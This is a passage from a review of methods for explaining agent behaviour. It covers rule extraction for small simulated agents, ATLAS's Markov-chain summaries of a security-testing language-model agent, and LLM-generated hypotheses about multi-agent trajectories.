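Most of the evidence comes from small agents in simulators. They move through grids, play arcade games, balance poles, drive simulated cars, control simulated robots or switch traffic lights. The physical pendulum used by Engelhardt and colleagues is a rare exception. LEGIBLE's agents, which are typical, had networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, and in Pac-Man they received 69 or 117 numbers as input and chose among five actions. Tappler and colleagues report that, even among these small agents, enforcing rules does not work well for those trained with PPO.

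*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* presents its tree-based method as suitable for any model whose trajectories can be sampled. Language-model agents meet that condition, but their trajectories consist of free text and commands. Before a rule learner can use them, someone has to decide which passages count as the same situation and which commands count as the same action.

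In *ATLAS* (2026), Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues use a language model to propose categories for an agent's actions and the responses it receives, merge categories with similar meanings, and label every step. A second program combines steps with similar continuations into a Markov chain, a diagram of states and the probabilities of moving between them. The chain summarises behaviour over time instead of listing if-then rules.

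They applied the method to a language-model agent that tests computer security, with 20 runs on each of 12 tasks. On one task, the chain showed that the agent often kept exploring after finding what it needed, and finished immediately in only 30% of cases. Twenty runs are few for a summary of this kind, because a behavior that appears in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of being absent from all 20.

Related methods also do not produce rule sets. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cite work by Koohestani and colleagues that comes closer, because it uses predicates from decision trees to group the states in agents' logs, but its purpose is to monitor agents while they run. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a language model summarise batches of trajectories and propose 10 to 20 hypotheses about the agents' behaviour. These hypotheses may be easier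 to read than rules, but their fidelity cannot be scored until someone turns them into predictions that can be tested against a log.
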